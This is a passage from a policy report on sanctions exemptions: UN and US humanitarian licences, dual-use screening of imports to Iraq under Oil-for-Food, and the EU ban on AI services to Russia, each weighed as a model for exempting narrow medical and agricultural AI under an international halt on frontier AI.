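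The NGO licences are broader than the UN text. OFAC's *Supplemental Guidance for the Provision of Humanitarian Assistance* (2023) describes the permitted work as noncommercial activities meant to benefit civilians directly, including education, environmental protection and peacebuilding as well as relief. An NGO doesn't need to take part in a UN plan. The same rule on payments to blocked persons applies. If an urgent operation requires a payment beyond those limits, OFAC asks the NGO to contact it and promises to handle the case quickly.

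The last family covers food, medicine and medical devices, along with spare parts and software updates for the devices. It leaves little room for medical AI, because OFAC permits these items only for an individual whose property it has blocked, and only in quantities that fit personal, non-commercial use. A blocked individual with an insulin pump can have its software updated, but a blocked hospital can't use this licence to update its X-ray reader. Some programmes have separate, wider permissions for medical sales, and OFAC (2022) confirmed that the new licences did not restrict the existing ones for Iran, Syria and Crimea.

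### What a bank has to check

OFAC allows banks to run accounts and process payments for anyone whose activity the December 2022 licences permit. The standard of care is similar to the one for cloud companies under the Iran licence. A bank may rely on what it learns in the ordinary course of business unless it has reason to know that the payment is not licensed.

Suppose a medical charity asks its American bank to pay a fuel wholesaler in Yemen for diesel to run a hospital's generators. The bank would screen the names against OFAC's list, read the stated purpose of the payment and consider what it already knows about the charity. It would not have to find out whether the diesel reached the hospital. If the bank knew from its own files that the wholesaler belonged to a blocked person, it would have to stop the payment. OFAC's usual assurance to non-Americans also covers foreign banks and aid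 groups in such cases.

OFAC also states that it does not focus enforcement on unintentional, incidental benefits to a listed group where the need is urgent and the place dangerous. This policy covers only OFAC's own rules. Debarre notes that the licences do not cover the criminal laws against material support for foreign terrorist organisations, under which American prosecutors could charge an aid worker even over an incidental benefit. She also cites laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, which contain no humanitarian exemption, as a reason banks keep refusing payments. A bank's compliance officer has to consider all of these laws as well as OFAC's rules.

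### Whether it works

The United States, Britain and the EU changed their rules quickly. By November 2024 the EU had put humanitarian exemptions into 34 of its 41 sanctions regimes, 31 of them in the resolution's exact words. Britain had implemented the exemption for UN sanctions but had not extended it to all its own. Implementation elsewhere is hard to assess because many countries have no national law for applying UN sanctions. The UN sanctions committees issued guidance more slowly than the resolution implied. Only the North Korea committee had issued a notice by November 2023. A year later six committees had, but eight regimes still had no notice, including those on ISIL and Al-Qaida, Yemen and Haiti.

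Aid groups report gains from the exemption. In Yemen, one organisation got a bank to release blocked payments by explaining the exemption to the bank's head of compliance. In Libya and north-western Syria, money-transfer companies that had refused to serve aid groups began to accept them. Donors became willing to pay for work in parts of eastern Congo that a listed group controls. The organisations wanted the exemption kept and gave these accounts while the Council was deciding whether to keep it. But the accounts describe particular payments and contracts, and the same groups complained openly about what had not improved.

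The numerical evidence is more limited. In the months after the vote, banks investigated 40 percent fewer payments by the Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid organisation. The council then reported that "de-risking", the practice of refusing or dropping customers who look risky, had risen by 300 percent as of November 2023. Debarre gives no baseline for the rise, and the two figures may measure different things. If both counted investigations and the rise started from the lower level, 100 investigations would have fallen to 60 and then risen to 240. Debarre attributes the spike to outside events and to the practices of some correspondent banks, which pass payments between countries. The war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, may explain part of it.

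At a meeting that same month, an unnamed participant reported 44 percent fewer payment investigations than in the same period of 2022, according to the International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action in UN Sanctions and Counterterrorism Regimes* (2023). The participant may have been from the same organisation. Nobody seems to have compared groups that the exemption covers with groups that it doesn't, so it is hard to say how much of any change the resolution caused.

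The evidence on diversion has a similar weakness. Debarre found that aid groups, governments and UN sanctions experts had reported no sign that the exemption had led to diversion or to a significant rise in incidental benefits. The American representative said much the same when the Council extended the exemption, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2761 (2024), Security Council Approves Continued Humanitarian Exemption* (2024). This is encouraging, since many people were looking for abuse and had a reason to publicise it. But the evidence comes largely from organisations that would have to report their own losses, and successful diversion is unlikely to leave a record. A sham charity set up by a listed group also falls outside the exemption, so its thefts need not count as abuse of it, although this was the case that worried India most.

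### Over-compliance, with numbers

Banks were refusing legal payments long before 2022. A 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American group that represents non-profits, found that two-thirds of US organisations working abroad had banking problems. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* reports that banks had delayed transfers for 37 percent of the organisations, closed accounts for 6 percent and refused to open them for 10 percent. In Britain, 79 percent of the 34 charities in a Charity Finance Group survey had difficulties with mainstream banks, according to the Charity & Security Network. The British sample is small, and charities with complaints were probably more likely to answer.

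A refused payment can put aid workers in danger. Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* quotes an aid worker in the Middle East whose local suppliers came to the field offices and demanded payment at gunpoint. The same report found that 68 percent of the Muslim-led charities that responded had trouble opening bank accounts. If banks judge risk partly by a customer's religion, a clearer exemption will not help much.

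The Somali case suggests that banks and others do adapt to a humanitarian exemption, but slowly. The Council exempted aid from its sanctions on Somalia in 2010, and one organisation told the International Peace Institute in 2024 that they had only recently begun to behave as the Council intended. By that measure it is too early to judge Resolution 2664, but the reports so far are not encouraging. In June 2025 the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels to regions impacted by sanctions* called bank refusals an increasingly prominent problem. Gillard and Alderson reached a similar view that December. In August 2026 Millar and Tilahun's *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion* still described humanitarian exemptions as cumbersome and their licensing as slow.

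The Norwegian Refugee Council brought together experts from 15 international financial institutions, who recommended broad and uniform exemptions modelled on Resolution 2664. Uniformity saves banks money because their compliance departments can write one procedure for all regimes instead of reading forty sets of rules.

Medicine for Iran is the best-known example of over-compliance in ordinary trade. American law has allowed sales of medicine to Iran for more than two decades, yet many companies and banks withdrew after the United States restored full sanctions in 2018. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 on patients with epidermolysis bullosa, a genetic disease that makes the skin blister and tear at a light touch. The Swedish company that made their foam dressings had told an Iranian patients' group that it would do no business with Iran, even under the exemptions.

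The Swiss government tried to solve the problem by getting banks assurance for each payment. With the US Treasury, it negotiated a payment channel called the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement, through which Swiss companies could sell food, medicine and medical devices to Iran. Exporters and their banks gave Swiss officials detailed information about each deal and the Iranian buyers. The officials checked it and passed it to the Treasury, which in return assured the bank that it could process the payment. A trial in January 2020 paid for cancer and transplant drugs worth €2.3 million, and the channel opened fully a month later.

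The Swiss channel seems to have carried little trade after that, partly because Iran first had to get its own money to the Swiss bank, which the sanctions made hard. The assurance also added a step, since two governments now had to look at sales of medicine that any exporter could in theory make without permission. Debarre still recommends "letters of comfort" and promises of reduced penalties for banks. These may well be worth having, but judging by the Swiss channel, it seems best to keep the paperwork behind them short.

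### An AI exemption based on provider and purpose

Drafters of an AI exemption could not simply copy paragraph 1 of Resolution 2664, because it does not apply to trade bans. A halt agreement would mainly restrict trade in chips, cloud computing and research services, so they would at least have to extend the wording to cover those restrictions.

Under such a rule, the World Health Organization (WHO) could supply clinics in a sanctioned country with programs that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, because it is a UN agency and screening for the disease plainly supports a basic human need. The WHO has recommended these programs since 2021 as an alternative to human readers when screening people aged 15 and over. The rule would also protect the vendor, the cloud host and the bank. The UN's agricultural agency could probably bring in a model that detects wheat disease, and its weather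 agency could bring in one that forecasts floods.

The exemption would not cover ordinary trade. A private clinic that bought the same X-ray program from the vendor's sales office would break the ban, as would a farming cooperative that paid for the wheat model. This would be tolerable in a famine, where aid agencies handle much of the supply. But the countries most able to build frontier AI are large and fairly rich, and they generally have no UN response plan for an NGO to take part in. If one of them stayed outside a halt agreement, many of the listed types of provider would be absent there, and most of the useful narrow AI that its people wanted would come from companies.

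Even so, limiting the exemption to known organisations has advantages besides making names easy to check. The WHO has a reputation to lose and will still exist next year, which may not be true of a trading company set up last month. A committee that can add "appropriate others" could also admit a trusted software company without renegotiating the agreement, and remove it if it misbehaved.

The more serious weakness is that paragraph 1 contains no test of what a product can do. It treats a program that only reads X-rays the same as a general assistant that reads them and also writes training code. The word "necessary" limits this problem somewhat, since an agency would struggle to argue that it needed a frontier model to screen for tuberculosis when a small program does the job. But the agency itself judges what is necessary, and a general model may be cheaper and easier to maintain than six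 narrow ones.

The Council's standard of reasonable efforts also assumes that losses are limited. A militia that takes a tenth of the flour in a convoy gets only that tenth, and the agency can try to lose less next time. A laboratory that copies a model's parameters from a clinic's server has the whole model permanently, and nobody may notice because the clinic still has its copy. This hardly matters for the X-ray program, because the laboratory has no use for it. But with a capable general model, one theft could do most of the damage that the ban was meant to prevent.

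Yearly briefings would be too slow to catch misuse of hardware. Within the 60 days allowed for answering the Coordinator, a laboratory that obtained a thousand H100 chips from an aid programme and ran them at full speed could finish several training runs of the size that MIRI would cap. An aid agency will rarely need a thousand chips for clinics, so a simple limit on computing power per project would probably not hinder its work much.

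Agencies could avoid much of this risk by keeping the model abroad. A clinic would send its X-rays to a server in another country and get back a result, without holding the model's parameters or any AI chips. This works only where the connection is reliable and patient records are allowed to leave the country, and many of the places that most need help with X-rays meet neither condition.

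## Screening dual-use imports to Iraq, 1990–2003

Resolution 2664 lifted asset freezes for aid but left trade bans in force, so applying it does not require deciding whether a particular pump or computer is safe to sell. In the 1990s, the UN had to make that decision for almost everything Iraq legally bought abroad. It started with a short list of permitted goods and, less than a year before the 2003 invasion, adopted a long list of restricted ones.

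### From total embargo to Oil-for-Food

The Security Council imposed the embargo on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Resolution 661 banned all trade with Iraq except in medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. A committee of all 15 Council members, usually called the 661 Committee, supervised the ban. After the Gulf War the Council kept the embargo to make Iraq give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and sent inspectors to check.

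The exceptions for food and medicine did little for Iraq while it could not sell oil to pay for these goods. Iraq turned down the Council's offers of limited oil sales in 1991. By 1996 the average Iraqi ate about 1,275 calories a day, compared with a standard requirement of 2,100, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

The Council tried again with Resolution 986 in April 1995, and Iraq agreed to the terms a year later. The resulting Oil-for-Food Programme ran from December 1996 to November 2003. Buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a UN-controlled account, and the UN used that money to pay Iraq's foreign suppliers once its agents had confirmed the goods had arrived. From December 2000, 72 percent of the revenue went to civilian goods, and most of the rest compensated victims of the invasion of Kuwait. Almost $31 billion worth of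 goods reached Iraq under the programme, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *In Brief* (2003).

The Council removed its limit on oil sales in 1999, and Iraq's purchases expanded beyond food and medicine to generators, telephone exchanges and oil equipment, which are much harder to screen than flour. Iraq kept the right to choose suppliers and negotiate prices, a concession that later cost the programme billions of dollars.

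### How one member could stop a contract

Until 2002, a supplier's government sent each contract to the Office of the Iraq Programme, the UN body that ran Oil-for-Food, which passed most contracts on to the 661 Committee. Any member could put a contract on hold without the others' agreement, and one doubtful item held up the rest of the contract. From 1999 the Office could approve some goods itself, mainly food, medical supplies and other items on pre-approved "fast track" lists, but the committee still had to approve everything else.

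The United States placed about 90 percent of the holds. GAO estimated that about 60 American officials examined every proposed sale of goods that might help Iraq's military, and only Britain and Norway also reviewed all contracts. UN News' *Iraq* reported that the total on hold reached about $3.7 billion in May 2001, when a single $147 million electricity contract accounted for most of one week's increase. By April 2002, $5.1 billion was on hold, compared with about $23 billion the Council had approved since the programme began.

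Members usually justified a hold by saying that the contract lacked technical specifications or that the goods had a possible military use. One hold stopped $34 million of water-supply trucks until the supplier explained what they were made of and how much weight they could bear. The questions were reasonable, since a truck that can carry a very heavy load can presumably carry a missile, and the metal of a tank affects which chemicals it can hold. But towns without clean water had to wait while the supplier answered them. Syria's ambassador told the Council that members were blocking contracts for political reasons.

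The withdrawal of the weapons inspectors in December 1998 probably made holds more attractive. Under a 1996 resolution, inspectors had checked dual-use imports at the border and where Iraq used them (Congressional Research Service, 2002). After they left, an official in Washington who worried that Iraq might misuse a pump had no reliable way to find out where it would end up. Placing a hold on the pump avoided that uncertainty and did almost no harm to the official's own government.

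The UN still had people in Iraq, but their powers were limited. At four border crossings, 78 contract staff checked shipments against their papers and looked inside about 7 to 10 percent of approved deliveries. They could not stop goods that came in outside the programme. Inside the country, 158 observers from nine UN agencies tracked the goods, but they were not weapons inspectors, had to travel with government escorts, and could not make random checks.

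### Reversing the default

On 14 May 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1409. From 30 May, when it took effect, Iraq could import any civilian goods through the programme unless they matched an entry on the Goods Review List. Listed goods could still be imported only with the committee's approval, and arms remained banned outright.

The list was 300 pages long, according to a US government summary, *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List*. Much of it came from existing lists of nuclear, chemical, biological and missile-related items and from the controls of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Another part covered nine categories, including computers, telecommunications and lasers. The United States and Russia did not agree on that part until April 2002.

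When drafters leave a harmless product off a list of permitted goods, civilians go without it until someone adds it, but when they leave a dangerous product off a list of restricted goods, the buyer gets it. Under the old system the Council had mostly made the first kind of mistake, which did it increasing political damage, and in 2002 it accepted more risk of the second.

The UN Security Council limited that risk by ordering regular reviews of the list. In December 2002, seven months after the change, *S/RES/1454 (2002)* revised the list and the procedures for applying it, and ordered another review within 90 days. The resolution also called for consumption rates, so that screeners could judge whether Iraq was ordering more of a substance than its civilians could use.

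The UN also kept using permitted lists. In October 2002 the committee approved a "blue list" of 5,888 items that the Office could clear without sending them to the weapons experts, and it rejected only 103 of the items proposed. In practice, the UN cleared some goods at once, compared others with the restricted list, and left items on that list for the committee to decide.

### One contract through the new procedure

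In December 2000 the committee put on hold an $80 million contract for two gas turbines for the Dibis power plant. The contract was still on hold when Resolution 1409 passed. The Council's new procedure, which the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002) sets out in full, required the Office to review all the old holds. The Office returned contracts containing items on the earlier weapons-related lists to the suppliers' governments, which could reapply, and sent the rest for a new technical review.

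The supplier's government started a new application by submitting the contract and complete technical specifications. The Office had 10 working days to register it. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and UNMOVIC, the UN's weapons inspection commission, then had another 10 working days to compare each item with the list. If they did nothing in that time, the contract counted as approved.

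The experts could also ask for more information, which suspended the review deadline. A supplier that did not answer within 90 days went on an inactive list, and after another 90 days the application lapsed. In the Dibis case, the supplier provided the details, the reviewers found no listed items, and the Office approved the turbines without returning to the committee. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Weekly Update* (2002) reported the approval in late October, 22 months after the hold.

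If the experts had found a listed item, such as a restricted computer in the control system, the rest of the contract would have counted as approved. The supplier's government would have had 10 working days to contest the finding with new information, and the experts' second answer would have been final. The item would then have gone to the committee, which had 10 working days to approve it, approve it on conditions, refuse it or ask for more information. Here too, no response within that time meant approval. After a refusal, the government had 30 working days to submit new facts, and the committee had to give a final decision within five working days.

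If nobody asked for extra information, these limits added up to 20 working days for a contract with no listed items and 40 for one with a listed item that nobody contested. A refusal followed by a last-minute petition could bring the total to 75. A member could still object to a listed item but could no longer hold up goods that the experts had found to be off the list.

### What happened to the backlog

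The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraphs 7 and 8* (2002) states that 2,202 contracts worth more than $5.4 billion were on hold at the end of June 2002. By 10 January 2003 the Office had approved 999 of them, worth more than $1.7 billion. That was 45 percent of the held contracts but less than a third of their value, so the larger contracts were taking longer.

The UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Weekly Update* (2003) reported that the UN had processed 4,838 contracts under the new rules and approved 3,456 of them. Another 1,186, worth about $3.6 billion, needed further technical details from their suppliers. The Secretary-General's report had described processing times as well within the limits, but contracts waiting for suppliers did not count against those limits. Under the old system, a government could object to a contract without giving a reason.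 The new system instead raised specific questions that a supplier could answer, but the delay could be just as long for a hospital waiting for a generator.

The experts had found listed items in only 207 contracts, and the committee had reviewed 103 of these. It approved 24, worth $9.6 million, and refused 53 others, worth $171.6 million, pending appeal. It rejected nine for a "high risk of diversion to military use". Similar fears may have led to some of the other refusals, but the committee was still stopping a tiny share of the trade.

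These results suggest that the old system had blocked much harmless trade. But the experts checked goods only against a list, so their approval did not prove that nobody could misuse a product. Doubtful goods may also have been more common among the contracts that still lacked technical details.

Faster approval also helped Iraqis less than one would expect from the numbers, because oil exports, which paid for the imports, had fallen from over 2 million barrels a day in 2000 to under 1 million. By January 2003, 2,329 approved contracts worth some $4.4 billion were unfunded.

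### Vaccines for livestock

Most of the listed items that the experts found in the first four months were heavy vehicles, but some were veterinary vaccines. The strongest reason to control these was that Iraq had admitted to UN inspectors that it made botulinum toxin, a lethal poison, at a plant near Baghdad built to produce vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease. Vaccine makers and germ-weapons makers use similar vessels to grow microbes. Some vaccines also contain live, weakened organisms, which a buyer can multiply.

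But Iraqi farmers needed vaccines, especially because inspectors had disabled that plant. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in the late 1990s infected about a million cattle and sheep. The Secretary-General reported in 2002 that imported vaccines and veterinary instruments had improved animal health, and that output of poultry, meat and eggs had doubled in central and southern Iraq. The weakened strains used in some vaccines are also a poor starting point for a weapon, and standard foot-and-mouth vaccine contains only killed virus.

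The case for letting in finished vaccines seems stronger, if screeners look closely at the equipment for making them. Checking orders against consumption rates would help with killed vaccines, because a country with a known number of cattle needs a predictable number of doses. It would help much less with live vaccines, since a laboratory that wanted the organism would need only one vial.

### Kickbacks and surcharges

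The UN's screeners looked mainly for military uses and paid much less attention to prices, and Iraq took advantage of this. In 2004 the UN Secretary-General appointed the Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Its final report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), put Iraq's illicit income under the programme at $1.8 billion. About $1.02 billion came from fees for supposed after-sales service, $530 million from fees for transport inside Iraq and $229 million from surcharges on oil.

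If a company was willing to sell pumps for $10 million, Iraqi officials could ask it to quote $11 million and pay the extra million back as a service fee. The UN account paid the full $11 million, so Iraq turned $1 million that it could spend only on approved civilian goods into cash that it could spend on anything. Iraq also sold oil below the market price and privately collected part of the difference from the buyer as a surcharge.

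The inquiry linked kickbacks to the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that sold goods to Iraq, and surcharges to the contracts of 139 of the 248 companies that bought Iraqi oil. It warned that companies on its lists may not have known of the payments, since agents might have made them. The kickbacks came to about 4.5 percent of the $34.5 billion in goods sold.

The Office of the Iraq Programme was supposed to check prices but lacked clear authority to reject a contract because of its price. GAO's *United Nations* (2006) reports that the office's records showed specific price concerns for only about 70 of some 30,000 contracts. The oil surcharges were easier to stop. From October 2001 the committee set the price of Iraqi oil only after delivery, so buyers no longer had a known discount from which to pay a surcharge.

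Iraq earned much more by selling oil outside the programme. GAO estimated its smuggling income at $5.7 billion to $8.4 billion over the life of the programme, and a 2004 CIA investigation put it at $10.9 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Security Council knew that Jordan, Turkey and Syria were buying this oil and did little about it. Jordan and Turkey were American allies whose trade had suffered from the embargo, and they were among the countries that had to enforce it.

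### Whether the goods reached weapons programmes

Corruption on this scale does not show that Iraq diverted approved goods to weapons. In May 2002 GAO reported indications from several sources that Iraq was still developing weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, the United States sent a team of weapons experts, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for them. The group reported in 2004 that it had found no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

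Screening helped keep Iraq from rearming, but it is hard to say how much. GAO concluded in 2006 that the committee, and above all its American and British members, had kept Iraq from importing dual-use items through the programme. But inspectors had already destroyed much of Iraq's weapons industry before 1998, and the Iraq Survey Group believed that Saddam Hussein was waiting for sanctions to end before he rebuilt it. UN control of about 90 percent of Iraq's oil revenue probably mattered as much as screening individual items. Iraq's military spending fell from an average of more than $18.8 billion a year in the 1980s to an estimated $1.4 billion a year from 1995.

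Kickbacks still affected security indirectly. The Survey Group found that Iraq had used illicit income to buy conventional military goods through front companies and friendly governments. Iraq was also building missiles that exceeded the Council's range limit of 150 kilometres. An official who correctly judged that a shipment of pumps was harmless might have approved a contract whose hidden fee paid for military goods. A halt agreement would face the same problem if it allowed a state laboratory's parent ministry to buy harmless AI products at prices that nobody checked.

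### What could carry over to AI

The procedure used for Iraq would suit AI servers fairly well. Servers have model numbers and published specifications, they are shipped as physical goods, and an observer can check a year later whether they are still in the hospital that ordered them. Technical experts could compare them with a list under fixed deadlines, and governments would decide only the doubtful cases. A conditional approval could limit the number of chips to what a hospital needs, much as consumption rates were used to limit chemical imports.

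Software is harder to screen this way, because it doesn't pass through border posts and vendors keep updating it. If a vendor updated its X-ray program every week and each version took the full 20 working days to clear, four updates would always be waiting, including any urgent security fixes. Approving the product once would avoid the delay, but then nobody would review later versions.

A reviewer also learns less from a model's specifications than from a truck's. The metal and load limit of a water tanker cover most of what matters about it, but a model's size and advertised purpose don't show whether it can also write training code. The experts would have to test for that, and tests can miss abilities. In Iraq, inspectors could correct a mistaken approval by finding the equipment and destroying it. They cannot do this with software, because the buyer may have made any number of copies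 that a warehouse count would not find. Of the goods in dispute in Iraq, live vaccines were the most similar to software in this respect, since the buyer could grow more.

The UN held Iraq's oil money, so it could also refuse to pay a supplier. A halt coalition would be unlikely to control the revenue of a country rich enough to build frontier AI, so an exporter who broke the rules could expect full payment.

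These differences change which kind of list is safer. A restricted list with a numerical limit could work for chips, since officials can usually add a missing chip before a buyer has imported many. For models, one omission could permanently release a dangerous system, which favours a list of permitted products. MIRI's draft agreement takes a similar approach to research, with a list of approved training methods. Silence could also no longer count as approval, at least for anything more capable than an X-ray reader. But if silence meant refusal, a government that distrusted a sale could block it by doing nothing, as governments did with the Dibis turbines for 22 months.

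## The EU ban on AI services to Russia

The EU's ban on AI services to Russia depends on who the customer is, whereas the UN's experts checked Iraq's imports item by item against a list. Since 25 November 2025, European companies may not give a Russian company access to any AI model they host, however simple. The ban does not stop them from selling a private individual in Moscow access to their most capable model.

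The Council of the EU adopted the ban on 23 October 2025 as part of its 19th package of sanctions over Russia's war against Ukraine. One law in the package, Regulation 2025/2033, rewrote Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, the main EU law restricting trade with Russia. Article 5n had banned accounting and consulting services to Russian organisations since June 2022, and the Council later added legal advice, IT consultancy and several other services.

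### What counts as an AI service

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2025) bans AI services consisting of "access to models or to platforms for their training ...". A separate point bans quantum computing and high-performance computing, including access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. According to the preamble, the aim is to restrict services that enhance Russia's technological capabilities. The EU imposed the same restrictions on Belarus on the same day, according to Hughes Hubbard's *European Union Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia*, which closed an obvious way around the ban.

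The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), a set of answers updated on 22 January, explains these terms. Access to models means that a provider hosts a trained model and a customer sends it questions or data. The Commission's examples include chatbots, image generators and specialised models for translation, transcribing speech or writing code. Platforms are services on which customers train, fine-tune or run their own models. The computing ban covers both supercomputer time and the rental of a single virtual machine with a GPU.

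Neither ban has a size threshold. A program that recognises wheat rust in photographs might have a few million parameters and run on a phone, while a frontier model needs a data centre, but a Russian farming company may not use either through a European provider. The Commission says the computing ban is meant to block "large-scale computational power", but it doesn't specify how many chips or FLOP count as large-scale.

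The AI ban may depend more on how a vendor delivers a model than on what the model can do. The Commission describes hosted models, so selling a Russian clinic an X-ray program to run on its own computer seems to fall outside the ban. The Commission doesn't treat retail sales of off-the-shelf software, or automatic updates to it, as IT consultancy either. Maintaining the program or adapting it for the clinic does count, so that would need a permit. However, the words "access to models" could also be read to cover models that run on the customer's own computer, including open-weight models that a Russian company downloads.

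### Who may not receive the services

Article 5n covers services to the Russian government and to "legal persons, entities or bodies established in Russia". The European Commission confirms that private individuals in Russia fall outside the ban. But the ban binds individual suppliers as well as companies, so a French freelancer may not run a fine-tuning service for a Russian firm, and neither may a French employee of that firm.

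Whether a company may buy the service often depends on its legal structure. A Russian company's branch in Cyprus has no legal personality of its own, so it counts as established in Russia and may not buy the service. A Cypriot subsidiary of the same company may buy it, provided the service does not actually benefit the parent. European suppliers may not route the service through their own subsidiaries abroad, because Article 5n also prohibits indirect supply.

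Providers find it much harder to tell whether a person is using a service for herself or for her employer. An engineer at a Moscow software firm may open a personal account with a European chatbot. If she uses it for work, the provider is arguably serving her employer indirectly, but she gives the same name and address either way. Regulation 833/2014 protects suppliers who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking it. That protection is fair to providers, but it means a firm whose staff all use personal accounts may get most of what the ban was meant to deny it.

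The ban makes no exception for free services. The Commission says that lawyers may not give banned advice even without charge, and the same reasoning presumably applies to a free chatbot. The American licence for Iran, by contrast, lets even officials use free services.

European suppliers also need prior authorisation to provide the Russian government with any service that the regulation does not already ban. A supplier could therefore need a permit to sell a state hospital a service that it could sell freely to a private one.

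### Exemptions and derogations

EU law distinguishes exemptions, which apply automatically, from derogations, under which a national authority may permit a particular supply. Such a permit is similar to an American specific licence.

Article 5n has an automatic exemption for public health emergencies, natural disasters and urgent threats to health, safety or the environment. The exemption covers engineering, satellite services and business software, but the Council left out AI and high-performance computing. If a river floods a Russian town, a European company may send satellite images of the streets at once, but it needs a permit before giving the town's engineers access to an AI model that analyses them.

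The table lists every exception that applies to AI and high-performance computing services, based on the Council of the European Union's 2025 text. The deadline in the last row comes from the 21st package, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (Council of the European Union, 2026). "Partner countries" means countries on an EU list that includes the United States, Japan and Britain.

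| Provision | What it allows | Permit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5n(8a) | Services by EU nationals living in Russia since before 24 February 2022, for the exclusive use of employers there that EU or partner-country firms own or control | No |
| 5n(9b) | Services strictly necessary for Russian nationals to contribute to international open-source projects | Yes |
| 5n(10)(a) | Humanitarian purposes, such as delivering medical supplies or food, or evacuations | Yes |
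| 5n(10)(b) | Civil society work that directly promotes democracy, human rights or the rule of law in Russia | Yes |
| 5n(10)(c) | EU, member-state and partner-country embassies and consulates in Russia, and international organisations with immunity there | Yes |
| 5n(10)(d) | Critical energy supply within the EU, and imports of titanium, aluminium, copper, nickel, palladium or iron ore | Yes |
| 5n(10)(e) | Continuous operation of infrastructure, hardware or software critical for human health and safety or the safety of the environment | Yes |
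| 5n(10)(f) | Civil nuclear facilities and cooperation, medical radioisotopes and radiation monitoring | Yes |
| 5n(10)(g) | EU telecom operators' services needed to run and secure electronic communications, and data centre services in the EU | Yes |
| 5n(10)(h) | Exclusive use by Russian entities that EU or partner-country firms own or control, alone or jointly | Yes |
| 12b(2a) | Continued services strictly necessary for leaving Russia or winding down business there, until 31 December 2027 | Yes |

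Each row describes a customer, a supplier or a purpose, not a kind of model. No row covers ordinary medicine or farming. The Council could easily have included them, since another article of the same regulation lets authorities approve work on medical, agricultural and food products.

National authorities decide on the permits. A supplier applies in each member state from which it plans to provide the service, and a permit from one state is not valid in another. The authority may attach any conditions it thinks appropriate, and must tell the other states and the Commission within two weeks of granting a permit. It could consider an AI system's capability at this stage, for example by permitting an X-ray reader for a hospital but refusing the same hospital a general assistant. But it does not have to draw that distinction, and the 27 member states may draw it differently.

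The European Commission says the regulation does not allow anything like an American general licence. It cites a 2015 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must assess applications case by case, and it argues that approving a whole sector would create an exemption, which only the Council can do. The nearest substitute is a "bundled" permit that covers similar services to one Russian customer over a stated period. Germany's export control office, BAFA, has nonetheless issued General Approval No. 42 for transactions under Article 5n, according to VATupdate. It is unclear whether that approval covers AI services.

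### A hospital and a software firm

Suppose a private hospital in Kazan wants to send chest X-rays to a German company's server, which would estimate the chance of tuberculosis. The ban applies because the hospital is a legal person established in Russia and the German company hosts the model. The emergency exemption would not help, even in an epidemic.

The best derogation is probably the one for software critical to human health. It covers "continuous operation", which suits a hospital that already relies on the service better than a new customer. A new customer could try the humanitarian derogation, but the Council's examples of humanitarian purposes are relief work, and a commercial subscription at a working hospital seems different. The German company would apply to BAFA, which could ask why the hospital has no other way to read X-rays, limit the permit to X-rays and require quarterly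 reports. If a separate Finnish company ran the servers, it might need its own permit from the Finnish authorities.

In the second request, a software firm in Novosibirsk wants to rent eight H100 chips from a Finnish cloud company for a week to fine-tune a small open-weight model that reads invoices. Both the AI ban and the computing ban cover this, regardless of the amount of computation. At full speed, the chips could do about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in that week, less than half a percent of the training limit that MIRI suggests.

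A Russian-owned firm would have no derogation for ordinary commercial work. If a Dutch company owned the firm, the Finnish supplier could apply under the derogation for subsidiaries. The firm would then have to keep the service for its own exclusive use, which is awkward for a business that sells software.

The firm could also propose to release the result as open source, but that derogation requires the service to be "strictly necessary" for Russian nationals' contributions to an international project. Elsewhere in Article 5n, the Commission reads "strictly" to mean that there is no other way. If the Finnish authority took the same view, it could refuse because the firm can rent chips in Russia. The firm's developers could still use a hosted European model in their spare time as private individuals.

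A halt coalition would want nearly the opposite of these results. The hospital's model could contribute nothing to a frontier project, yet its supplier has to make a case to a government office. Meanwhile, an AI researcher with a personal account can question a general model at length and collect the answers for distillation. A coalition could borrow the EU's list of purposes, but it would have to add a test of the model itself and extend the restrictions to individuals, at least for general systems.

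### Later packages and enforcement

The Council has since revised Article 5n twice without softening the AI ban. The 20th package, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), added managed security services to the banned list in April. It also dropped the authorisation requirement for other services that Russian embassies in the EU strictly need. The 21st package, adopted in July, changed Article 5n only to allow travel reservation systems.

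As of early December 2026, no member state appears to have announced a penalty for supplying AI services to Russia. Suppliers may be complying, but small violations would also be hard to detect and even harder to prosecute. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make serious sanctions violations a crime, but lets them exempt services worth less than €10,000 from criminal liability, counting linked breaches together. At roughly €2 per chip-hour, the Novosibirsk firm's week of computing would cost under €2,700. The supplier could still face an administrative fine.

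Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update* advises companies to review their existing contracts and cloud-based services and to document their decisions. Compliance departments will follow such advice and may over-comply, because a provider that cannot tell private Russians from company staff can refuse both.

### Whether it has had any effect

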